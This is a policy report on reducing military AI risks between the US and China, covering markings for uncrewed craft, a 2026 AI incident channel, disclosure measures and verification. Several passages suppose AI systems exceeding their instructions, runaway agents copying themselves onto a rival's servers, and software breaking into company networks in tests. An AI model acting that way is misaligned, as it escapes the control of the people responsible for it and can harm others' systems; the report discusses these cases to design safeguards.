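Militaries may object that marking a craft as autonomous could help an enemy defeat it. An opponent who knows that software is in control could provoke the craft repeatedly, record how it reacts and look for a weakness. CNAS warns that rivals may confront uncrewed craft for this purpose. They could also repeatedly force a vessel off course if it always gives way.

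Much of this is true of crewed ships too. In 2009, the Chinese vessels that stopped in the path of the USNS Impeccable relied on its captain to avoid a collision. It would also be enough to mark a craft as uncrewed, without revealing whether a person or software is steering. The destroyer's crew may be able to see that nobody is aboard, so the mark would often disclose little. It would also stay accurate for longer than a label for autonomy, which could become wrong whenever the vessel switched from remote control to its own software. CNAS pointed out in 2021 that a misunderstood label could be as dangerous as none, because even operators have sometimes misjudged what their own automated systems would do.

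Marks would cause the most trouble for craft that are meant to stay hidden. A marking rule would probably have to exempt underwater gliders and uncrewed submarines except when they are on the surface, which is how the 1972 agreement treats crewed submarines.

Signals can also be faked. A vessel can broadcast a false name or position, and a government could deliberately send a craft into a rival's waters and then claim to have lost control of it. Naval crews can catch some of these lies by comparing a broadcast with radar and camera images. A newer ship-tracking system, which the IMO expects to bring into its rules in January 2028, will help authenticate who sent a message, but it cannot show that the sender is telling the truth.

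States could deter false claims of lost control by agreeing that each side may stop and tow away any craft the other reports as out of control, provided it returns the craft later. A government that lied would then risk losing the craft temporarily and exposing its equipment to a rival. The owner of a truly faulty craft would face the same risk, so the rule might also discourage honest reports. A short deadline for returning the craft and a ban on opening it would help, although the owner could not be sure that the other side had obeyed the ban.

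The hardest objection to answer is that states may attack uncrewed craft because nobody dies. The MQ-9 and glider cases both fit this pattern. *Wargame of Drones* argues that losing a drone should also provoke a milder response than losing a crewed aircraft, because it causes less anger and gives leaders less reason to weaken the attacker's forces. The study put national security professionals in simulated crises and varied whether the opponent shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft.

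Events in June 2019 partly support this argument. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump approved air strikes in response. He then cancelled them, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew probably helped prevent the strikes, but the United States still came close to attacking Iran over the loss of a drone.

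If leaders respond mildly to the loss of a drone, rivals may attack drones more often, and each attack carries some risk that a leader will react more forcefully. A shoot-second rule, which lets a drone fire back when attacked, might deter some of these attacks. But a drone that fires back can kill the crew of the ship that attacked it, so the rule would give up the main advantage of uncrewed craft in a crisis. Keeping uncrewed craft unarmed in tense areas would preserve that advantage, but more of them would be lost.

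Accidents are easier to address than interference or seizure, because neither the US nor the Chinese navy gains when an autonomous vessel hits a destroyer by mistake. The United States could therefore apply the collision and signalling rules to its own uncrewed and autonomous craft now, and seek China's agreement on interference and seizure later.

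## How would an AI incident channel between rivals work?

A navy that loses control of an autonomous vessel, or a government whose cyber agent has broken into the wrong network, needs to tell its rival quickly and convince the rival that the message is true. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could in principle help with both tasks, but neither government has published any rules for it.

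### One sentence from each government

According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the United States and China could notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, put the idea to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the two sides had kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

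President Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. The presidents finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), and each government then published its own summary. AI is the seventh item in China's summary, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Under it, the two countries would set up an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

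*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese wording side by side, and the two are almost identical. The American version puts the next exchange "by" November instead of in November, and it refers to "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese summary uses "AI". The difference in name probably doesn't matter, since Washington uses SI for AI in general.

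Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange because they had already held one. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The foreign ministry listed the planned military memorandum on crisis communication separately, after the eight items. So far, then, economic officials have led the work on AI incidents, while the two militaries have been negotiating the memorandum.

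### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

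Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the incident channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm tone but continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day and reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks.

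Neither government appears to have announced a November session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have met quietly or counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. China publicised the September session within days, so the silence is weak evidence that no full session took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What nobody has specified

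Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what kind of notice each side would give. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had still not said by mid-November who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They have not announced a time limit for replies either.

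The most important unanswered question is whether the channel would cover military systems. Bessent's remarks about testing models before release suggest he was thinking mainly of commercial products, and EconoTimes says his aim is for each side to warn the other promptly about its own models. But the "national security incidents" in Lonergan's account could easily involve a military drone or cyber agent. A military agent may also run on a commercial model, which would make a purely civilian channel hard to define. If the two governments left out military systems, the channel would miss most of the ways AI could start a conflict.

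A channel between economic officials, linked to trade talks, might survive if Beijing suspended military contacts, as it has repeatedly done over Taiwan. These officials also meet often; the September trade talks were the eighth round. But a quarrel over chips or tariffs could interrupt the channel, and at the September summit the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, according to the Associated Press. A treasury official who received an alert about a drone would also have to find somebody in the Pentagon who could act on it.

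### What Sisson and Jiang propose

About two weeks before the summit, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had published more specific ideas in *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the American half, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the Chinese half. Both have taken part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. Sisson and other participants also drew on that dialogue in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

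AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes Sisson's argument that only humans should be allowed to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. Sisson reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by an intruder, and the victim might be unable to distinguish any of these from an attack the other government had ordered.

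Jiang wants explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments could otherwise accept the phrase while allowing very different degrees of autonomy. For example, an officer who approves each target and an officer who switches on a system for a week might both count as in control.

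His other proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. It is meant for situations in which one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

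Sisson's rule would prevent some accidents, while Jiang's hotline would help after one. If both countries obeyed the rule, accidental attacks on nuclear command systems would become rarer. Any attack that did occur would then be more likely to be deliberate, and a hotline message calling it an accident would be harder to believe. The rule would still be worth adopting, because there would be fewer attacks to explain. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

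### Which events, and who reports them

The 1988 agreement on missile launch notices has a trigger that nobody can dispute, a launch, but AI failures have no such clear threshold. Software makes small mistakes constantly, and duty officers who received a notice about each one would soon stop reading them. If the threshold were very high, officers would never use the channel and would be out of practice when they needed it.

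Reportable events would be easier to define by their effects than by their causes, because the owner of a system usually sees what it is doing long before finding out why. An event might qualify if an AI system was acting outside its orders or no longer accepting them, and had reached, or might soon reach, the other country's territory, forces or networks. A drone drifting towards a border would qualify, as would an agent that had copied itself onto servers in the other country. The tests in which software from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks would not qualify unless one of the networks belonged to a Chinese company.

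Washington and Beijing may disagree about what counts as a serious incident. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a possible danger to the ruling party as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report an American chatbot that spread damaging stories about Chinese leaders, while Washington would regard those stories as free speech. The two sides could avoid this argument by limiting the channel to physical danger, network intrusions and faults in warning systems.

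The rivals would also have to decide whether the affected country can use the channel to ask questions. Bessent has talked about warnings from the country whose model has failed, but the other country may well notice first. It could ask, for example, whether a particular vessel belongs to its rival's navy and is under control. That would give an owner who has not spotted the fault a chance to look for it.

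The people who discover a failure will often be company engineers or soldiers, who can't write to a foreign government themselves. Each country would therefore need one office, open at all hours, and a domestic rule requiring companies and military units to report to it. AsiaOne reports that China's foreign ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon are among the bodies that share responsibility for it. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges launch notices with Moscow, already has the staff and routines an American office would need.

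That office would also need authority to send a first notice without asking for permission. Chinese officials may have left some hotline calls unanswered because they were waiting for instructions. A standing order from the leadership could remove that wait for a short list of accidents. American officials would need a similar order, since a lawyer or press officer can delay a message as much as a party committee can.

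### The first message and its deadline

Jiang's three possible explanations (accidental, unauthorised or under investigation) are a good start for a standard form, but in the first hour the honest answer will nearly always be that the government is still investigating. The sender will know other things sooner, and they may be more useful to an officer who has to decide whether to shoot. A first notice could give:

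- the system's position, or the network addresses it is using;
- what it is doing, and whether it is armed or can spread;
- whether its owner can still stop it;
- whether anyone ordered the action, as far as the sender knows;
- what the sender wants the other side to do, such as keep clear or block an address;
- the time of the next update.

None of this would require the sender to explain how the software works, which is what militaries and companies most want to protect. But a navy that reports a vessel's position on the form reveals where it was operating. It may be too much to expect an intelligence service to report a runaway agent, since that would mean admitting it was running one.

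The deadline for sending a notice should run from when the owner notices the behaviour, not from when investigators find the cause. Otherwise a notice could come as late as India's did after its stray missile in 2022. One hour might be a realistic limit for a duty office with standing orders, though it would still be too long for some incidents. The receiver's deadline could be much shorter, because an officer or a machine can acknowledge a message without commenting on it. The two days that the UN allows for a reply in tests of its cyber directory would be far too long.

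Messages sent quickly will contain mistakes. If the sender says that a drone is unarmed and later discovers that it carried a missile, the receiver may conclude that the whole notice was a lie. The form should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it only believes. Both sides should also expect corrections, because a government that fears punishment for an error in its first message will wait until it is certain before sending one.

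### After the alert

A first notice can slow a crisis, but the receiver will want to know more. The sender could promise updates at fixed times, followed by a written account of the cause and the changes it has made. Officials could then discuss the year's incidents at a regular meeting, as the American and Soviet navies did under their 1972 agreement. The November plan to exchange methods for testing models would fit well into such a meeting, because a real failure gives engineers something specific to test for. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

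Confidentiality would make these accounts more candid, as it did in the naval reviews. AI companies have additional reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could invite lawsuits, lower their share price or reveal trade secrets. But complete secrecy would be dangerous if an AI agent were spreading through hospitals or power companies, because their engineers would need to know what to block. The two governments could agree to share technical warnings freely while keeping the explanation and the admission of fault private.

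A promise to keep an admission of fault secret might not last. A government whose citizens had died would find it hard to stay silent, and American officials might have to answer questions from Congress or a court. The channel would probably work best for incidents in which nobody had been hurt yet.

### Why "it was an accident" is weak evidence

A government that ordered an attack has nearly as much reason to call it an accident as a government that did not, because both want to avoid retaliation. Since the claim is also easy to make, the receiver learns very little from it.

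An invented example makes this exact. Suppose a cyber agent has damaged a military network, and the victim thinks it 50% likely that the other government ordered the attack. The victim believes that a guilty government would send a message calling it an accident 90% of the time, and an innocent one 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that the attack was deliberate:

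(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

The estimate falls from 50% to 49%. What matters is the ratio between the two chances, and 90 to 95 is close to even. Now suppose the message comes with logs, the records a system keeps of its commands and actions. An innocent government would still send them 95% of the time, but a guilty one could produce a convincing fake only 20% of the time. The same calculation gives:

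(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

Hard-to-fake logs therefore matter far more than the apology. The table shows two other cases, also with invented numbers.

| What the victim receives | Chance if the attack was deliberate | Chance if it was an accident | Estimate that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message at all | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| A message calling it an accident | 90% | 95% | 49% |
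| The same message with logs | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| A warning before the victim has noticed anything | 5% | 50% | 9% |

Silence is more informative than the bare message. Once both governments expect an innocent state to send a notice, a missing one looks suspicious, even if a duty officer is just waiting for permission to send it. A badly staffed channel could therefore be worse than having no channel.

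An early warning helps persuade the victim that an intrusion was accidental, because a government that has secretly broken into a network usually wants to stay there and has little reason to reveal an intrusion the victim has not found. The sender could also make its account more convincing by listing every machine the AI agent had entered, handing over the means of removing it, or letting the other navy tow a faulty vessel away. A guilty government could do these things too, but it would lose much of what it had gained from the attack.

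The example also depends heavily on the starting estimate. In a crisis, the victim might start out 90% sure that the attack was deliberate. Logs of the same quality would then lower that estimate only to 65%, which would reassure few leaders. The channel is therefore less persuasive when relations are bad, which is when rivals need it most.

Military secrecy could also stop innocent governments from releasing logs. If it stopped half of them, a rival that began with a 50% estimate of guilt would lower it to 29% after receiving logs and raise it to 62% after receiving none. An innocent government whose system was too secret to release logs would therefore look more guilty. The 20% chance of a successful fake is also the weakest assumption in the example. Whether engineers can make logs that are hard to alter, and whether a rival would trust them, is a separate technical question.

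### Machine speed, embarrassment and cover stories

AsiaOne reports the experts' warning that if an AI system interfered with nuclear command, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Like any hotline, the channel would probably be too slow for the first exchange between automated cyber defences, but it might still stop people from ordering a larger attack. Sisson's requirement that a person initiate certain attacks would apply from the start, but it would also have to cover automatic retaliation, or Jiang's chain of events could still happen.

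Software could send the first alert too. A drone that crossed a boundary by mistake could transmit its position and status to both countries' duty officers at once, without waiting for anyone to consult a minister. Navies might accept this for unarmed craft in peacetime, since the other side's radar would probably detect the drone anyway. They are unlikely to accept it for submarines or cyber agents. An intruder who gained control of the alert system could also send false notices in another country's name.

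Governments will probably be slower to report AI failures than stray missiles. A missile lands visibly, whereas a misbehaving agent may leave traces that its owner hopes nobody will find. The owner must weigh the certain embarrassment of reporting against the chance of discovery, and may reasonably keep quiet. Small incidents offer the best chance of changing this. If one side reports a harmless fault and the other acknowledges it politely, the next report becomes easier, but if the other side leaks the report to a newspaper, the first may stop reporting.

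The opposite danger is that governments send false reports. A government could announce that an agent had escaped, use the agent to damage a rival's network, and cite its warning as proof of good faith. Such false reports would also make honest warnings less credible. In the table, an early warning cuts the estimate to 9% because guilty governments rarely send one. If they sent one a quarter of the time, the estimate would fall only to 33%.

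Neither side can rule out deception of this kind, but it would get harder with repetition, because a rival would notice if one country's agents kept escaping into military networks and nowhere else. Rules that oblige the owner to shut down the system, help with repairs and pay for the damage would discourage faked accidents. They would also discourage honest reports, so the two governments would have to keep penalties low for minor faults and reserve the heavier obligations for incidents that caused serious harm.

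## What could states tell one another about their military AI in advance?

A message sent over an incident channel is easier to believe if it fits what the receiver already knew. Suppose the US Navy tells Beijing that one of its autonomous vessels has lost contact and is heading home. The message is plausible if Washington announced a year ago that its vessels return home when they lose contact, and Chinese crews have seen them do it. If Beijing has never heard of this rule, it may take the message for an excuse. Governments can provide this background in calmer times through transparency measures, in which they tell others about their forces, policies or testing.

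### From doctrine to test results

A government could disclose anything from a policy paper to the failure rate of a particular drone. The table lists the options from least to most revealing.

| Disclosure | What a rival learns | What the discloser risks |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Which decisions people are supposed to make | Charges of hypocrisy if it breaks its own policy |
| Weapons-review procedures | Who can stop a weapon, and on what grounds | Disputes over whether its reviews are thorough |
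| Testing standards | Which conditions a system has to cope with | Hints about conditions that nobody tests |
| Notice of exercises | When, where and with how many craft | Foreign ships and aircraft recording the exercise |
| Observers at demonstrations | How the equipment moves and how operators stop it | Clues about sensors, range and tactics |
| Shared test results | When and how often the system fails | A guide to defeating it |

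Even doctrine can be informative if it is specific. A directive that the Pentagon published in January 2023 required autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials had to approve most such weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary of defence could waive this review if there was an urgent military need. A Chinese reader could learn from this who was responsible and that the review might be waived in a crisis.

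Without naming any weapon, a government could explain how it conducts weapons reviews, which check whether its military could lawfully use a new weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members, including China and Russia, to conduct these reviews, and the United States conducts them under its own rules. Rivals would most want to know whether reviewers reassess a system after a software update, because an update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks.

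Testing standards are more sensitive. If a state discloses that its navy must test each autonomous vessel with the radio link jammed, a rival can infer that engineers have at least planned for a lost link. But if the disclosed standards include no test for false position signals, the rival might try sending them to the vessels.

States could announce the dates and area of an exercise and the number of uncrewed craft involved, much as they already announce missile launches. A coast guard that saw forty small boats moving together would then know why they were there. As with marks on the craft, the notice would only need to identify them as uncrewed.

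At a demonstration, foreign officers can watch a system avoid obstacles and obey an order to stop. The host chooses the route, the weather and the obstacles, so a smooth performance is weak evidence of how the system would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

Test results would fill that gap, but they would also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Suppose they showed that a drone mistakes fishing boats for patrol boats once in every 50 encounters in fog. A neighbour would have good reason to believe that a later attack on a fishing boat was an error, but an enemy would also know to approach in fog.

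### The same facts can help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Vaynman and a fellow political scientist, Andrew Coe, argue that this problem affects arms control in general. Rivals could often save money by limiting their weapons, but each will agree only if it can tell whether the other is complying. The information that proves compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. A deal is therefore possible only if each side can safely reveal enough to show that it is complying, and for many weapons this is impossible.

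After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searching for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to sites that Saddam Hussein's security forces used. Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons, but it resisted full inspection, partly because it feared this would expose the regime to attack. The fear had some basis, since American planners reportedly used what inspectors had learned to help choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

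Software can make the conflict worse. Every copy of a target-recognition program makes the same mistakes, so an enemy that finds one weakness can use it against a whole fleet. An enemy with its own copy could also search for weaknesses in private, altering images until one fooled the program. But engineers can correct software much faster than a shipyard can alter a hull, so information about an old version soon loses its value. A navy could release results for a version it had retired, though its rivals would learn less about the current one.

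AI companies have partly avoided this problem. In the proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building measures, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out that research on a model's safety is separate from research on its performance. Companies can therefore share safety tests without helping competitors build a better model. Safety and performance are harder to separate in military systems. A neighbouring state would want to know, for safety reasons, how a drone behaves when its radio is jammed, but an enemy could use the same information to exploit a weakness.

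Coe and Vaynman wrote about limits on weapons, which require enough monitoring to detect cheating. Voluntary disclosure has a more modest aim and lets each government choose what to release. A navy could publish how its vessels behave near foreign ships, which foreign crews will see anyway, and keep its targeting software secret. But rivals will suspect it of leaving out whatever looks bad, and may have no way to check.

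### Showing the hardware and hiding the code

Miotto tries to work within these limits by adapting the Vienna Document, the European rules on military transparency. Russia's war in Ukraine makes an amendment unlikely, so Miotto suggests that its participating states voluntarily extend the existing provisions to AI and that states elsewhere copy those provisions.

States participating in the Vienna Document already exchange their defence budgets and their plans for equipment, training and doctrine. Miotto would add spending on military AI, research, and new doctrines for using it. Senior officers could then question one another at the states' existing seminars on military doctrine.

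Under another provision, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous incident should inform the others through a point of contact, and an affected state can ask for an explanation. Miotto proposes applying this to AI failures and keeping a shared record of each one, with its location, the equipment involved and what went wrong, such as a misidentified target.

Members must also demonstrate new types of major weapons to one another. A host could show an armoured vehicle finding its own way across country without revealing its algorithm or training data. Miotto thinks states might even want to hold such demonstrations in front of adversaries to show off their progress. The proposal leaves out the observation of military activities, which states would find more intrusive.

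Miotto reasons that if a country sends self-navigating drones to its border, its neighbours may care more about why the drones are there than about whether the software works. This is convincing for a deliberate deployment, but less so for Miotto's other example, in which a drone's navigation fails and it enters a rival's airspace. The rival then needs to know how reliable the software is, and a demonstration of the vehicle would not help much.

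Under the rule on demonstrations, an old tank with new software may not count as a new type of weapon, even if it can now choose its own targets. Members could agree to close this gap by counting a system as a new type whenever an upgrade greatly increases what it does without an operator. They would still have to rely on each other's honesty, and that reliance failed badly in 2022, when Ukraine used the Vienna Document to question Russia. The plan also leaves out warships and nuclear command, where the United States and China have the most to fear from a mistake.

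### Lessons from a civilian law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Romansky, an analyst at a Dutch think tank, nevertheless draws four lessons from the Act for international talks: turn broad principles into practical steps, concentrate on risks, involve companies and researchers, and invest in an oversight body that collects information.

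The emphasis on risk is probably the most useful. The AI Act bans a few practices, puts strict duties on high-risk uses and leaves most others alone. Militaries could similarly share information about software that warns of missile attacks or selects targets, and leave out software that orders spare parts. This would avoid some of the arguments over how to define AI that have delayed other talks.

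The comparison is weaker on oversight, because European regulators can fine a company that breaks the AI Act but nobody can fine the American or Chinese military. Romansky accepts this and argues that exchanging information can be worthwhile even without verification. Missile launch notices only partly support this argument, because a rival can see a launch but not an AI testing programme.

### What governments have signed

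Governments have so far accepted general principles much more readily than specific disclosures. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its signatories promise to conduct legal reviews, test systems for well-defined uses, train their users and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they do this. Romansky counts 58 signatories, not including China or Russia. An early version included human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that clause before other countries joined.

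The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the outcome of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed that of the second, in Seoul in 2024 (Harjani and Liu, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, 2026). Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the outcome document at the time (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). A later list from Spain's Foreign Ministry, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names.

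Most of the 45 signatories are European, including the nuclear powers France and the United Kingdom. Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and nuclear-armed Pakistan also signed, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel did not. Very few rivals signed together, which is a bigger weakness for a confidence-building measure than the fall in the number of signatories. Pakistan signed without India, Ukraine without Russia, and the Philippines without China. The clearest exception is Greece and Türkiye, which both signed.

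The outcome document, REAIM (2026), is more practical than its predecessors. It encourages states to share their policies and their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, hold joint tabletop exercises, explore visits to one another's facilities, and consider arrangements for crisis communication. These measures are voluntary, and several apply only where feasible or "consistent with national security". The document also calls for states to test their systems thoroughly, but it contains no recommendation that they share the results.

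| Commitment | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM outcome, The Hague (2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | Launched it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM outcome, Seoul (2024) | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear decisions (2024) | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved |
| UN resolution 79/239 (2024) | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Opposed |
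| UN resolution 80/58 (2025) | Opposed | Did not oppose | Opposed |
| REAIM outcome, A Coruña (2026) | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi is the only item in the table that the United States and China made with each other. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is clear, but it covers only that final decision. A false warning of attack from software could still lead a president to order a nuclear strike. The two governments disclosed nothing about where they use AI in their warning systems.

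Nuclear powers have been reluctant to go further. Harjani and Liu note that when the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons in 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The REAIM summit's final text also omitted three proposals from an expert commission that the REAIM process had set up: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts.

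### From New York to Geneva

In resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that only 31 governments replied, compared with 73 in an earlier survey on autonomous weapons. In his report, Guterres encouraged regional transparency and confidence-building measures suited to AI, and recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

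A year later, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for Resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal talks. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States stayed away. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, but most agreed that they should talk again.

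Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the Geneva talks could grow into a single permanent forum, though they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that after more than a decade these talks had produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty by November 2026, because Russia blocked one, and that they will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to American as well as Russian opposition.

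Washington has changed its position the most. It led these efforts in 2023 but was avoiding most of them by 2026. That same year, however, it agreed to an AI incident channel with China, so it seems to object more to large forums and shared principles than to contact in general. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all helped fund a new UN centre on AI and security, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October the centre's parent body, UNIDIR, announced that the centre would host a forum on military AI, but UNIDIR's director was vague about what the forum would do. Rivals may find a research centre easier to support because it does not commit them to disclosing anything.

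### What became of the 2023 workshop's ideas

Shoker and colleagues describe a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held it when most defence ministries had barely considered these models, and staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and several think tanks took part. The measures they listed included hotlines, shared records of incidents, documents describing each model, marks on AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared tests.

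Governments and companies have since taken up several of these ideas, though others were proposing them too. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel. The 2026 REAIM text includes table-top exercises and encourages each military to keep its own system for reporting incidents. There is still no common record of military AI failures. China now requires labels on AI-generated content, and the AI Act contains a similar duty. These rules protect consumers but would not stop a hostile intelligence service from circulating an unlabelled video of a president ordering an attack.

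AI companies have gone furthest in telling outsiders about their systems. They now routinely release major models with system cards, which describe what each model is for, where it fails and how it performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. No military appears to share similar documents with its rivals.

Shoker and colleagues wanted cards for military systems to cover how crews work with the software, including their tendency to trust it too much. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which carried the advanced Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian but kept quiet, believing that Aegis was more likely to be right. If Iran had known beforehand that American officers deferred to the system, it might have been more willing to believe that the shooting was an accident. But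 the workshop's participants recognised that rivals have reasons to exaggerate or hide what their models can do, and that outsiders would struggle to check a card.

### Are declarations free?

Sceptics can argue that a declaration is so easy to sign that rivals learn as little from it as from an unsupported claim that an attack was an accident. A government can also easily support a principle without accepting a shared text. India told the Geneva talks that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reports, but it is not on the list of countries that endorsed a similar principle at A Coruña.

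Yet signing evidently has political drawbacks, since most of the 85 governments at that summit refused. According to Dawn, some were uneasy about the text even though it was not binding. Harjani and Liu treat endorsements as a "barometer" of how far governments will accept limits on military AI. But the United States endorsed the Seoul text and rejected the next one 17 months later, after a change of president, and its refusal probably reflected a new attitude to international agreements more than a new assessment of its weapons. Even if signing has political drawbacks, that does not show that the governments that sign will change how they build or use AI.

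Defenders of declarations can reply that these statements give other countries a standard to cite. Under the Political Declaration, the United States had promised to train personnel to understand the limits of AI systems and to avoid trusting them too readily. After the false report that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, Beijing could have cited that promise and asked what training the analyst had received, though it would have been in a stronger position to ask if it had made the same promise itself.

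Experience with the cyber norms suggests that states should not expect too much from declarations. Governments have cited the norms in many accusations since 2015, but state hacking has continued. Vague wording makes commitments easier to evade, since officials can defend almost any practice as "appropriate". Declarations may do more good inside a government, where an officer who wants more testing can point to a public commitment when a programme is short of time or money.

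States would find it harder to evade promises about visible conduct, such as those Shugart wants for encounters at sea. If a navy announced that its uncrewed vessels would answer any standard radio call within two minutes, foreign captains could test the promise every day.

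## Why is AI behaviour harder to verify than a ship's course or a satellite's orbit?

Verification means checking that a state does what it says without relying on its word. For AI, this ranges from easy to nearly impossible, depending on the claim. A foreign captain can time how long an uncrewed vessel takes to answer a radio call, but cannot tell whether a person or a program answered, which program it was, or what the vessel will do next week.

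### Four claims about one shot

Suppose an uncrewed boat fires near a foreign patrol ship. The boat's owner claims that it fired a single warning shot well wide of the ship, that an officer approved the shot, that the boat was running the software the owner had demonstrated to foreign officers a month earlier, and that it will never fire without an officer's approval.

A patrol ship's crew can use their own radar and cameras to check what a boat did, much as observers on the ground can check a satellite's orbit. Neither needs the owner's help. A cyber agent is harder to follow because its victim sees only the traces it leaves on the victim's own machines.

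The officer approved the shot out of the crew's sight, perhaps in a control room on another continent. The crew may have detected a radio signal just before the shot, but encryption would hide whether it was an order or a routine position check. To learn more, they need records that only the owner holds, and some reason to think the owner has not forged them.

A record of the officer's decision does not show which software the boat was running. Because the boat may be running a different version a week later, an inspector would need either access to its computer at the moment of the shot or evidence from it that the owner could not have altered.

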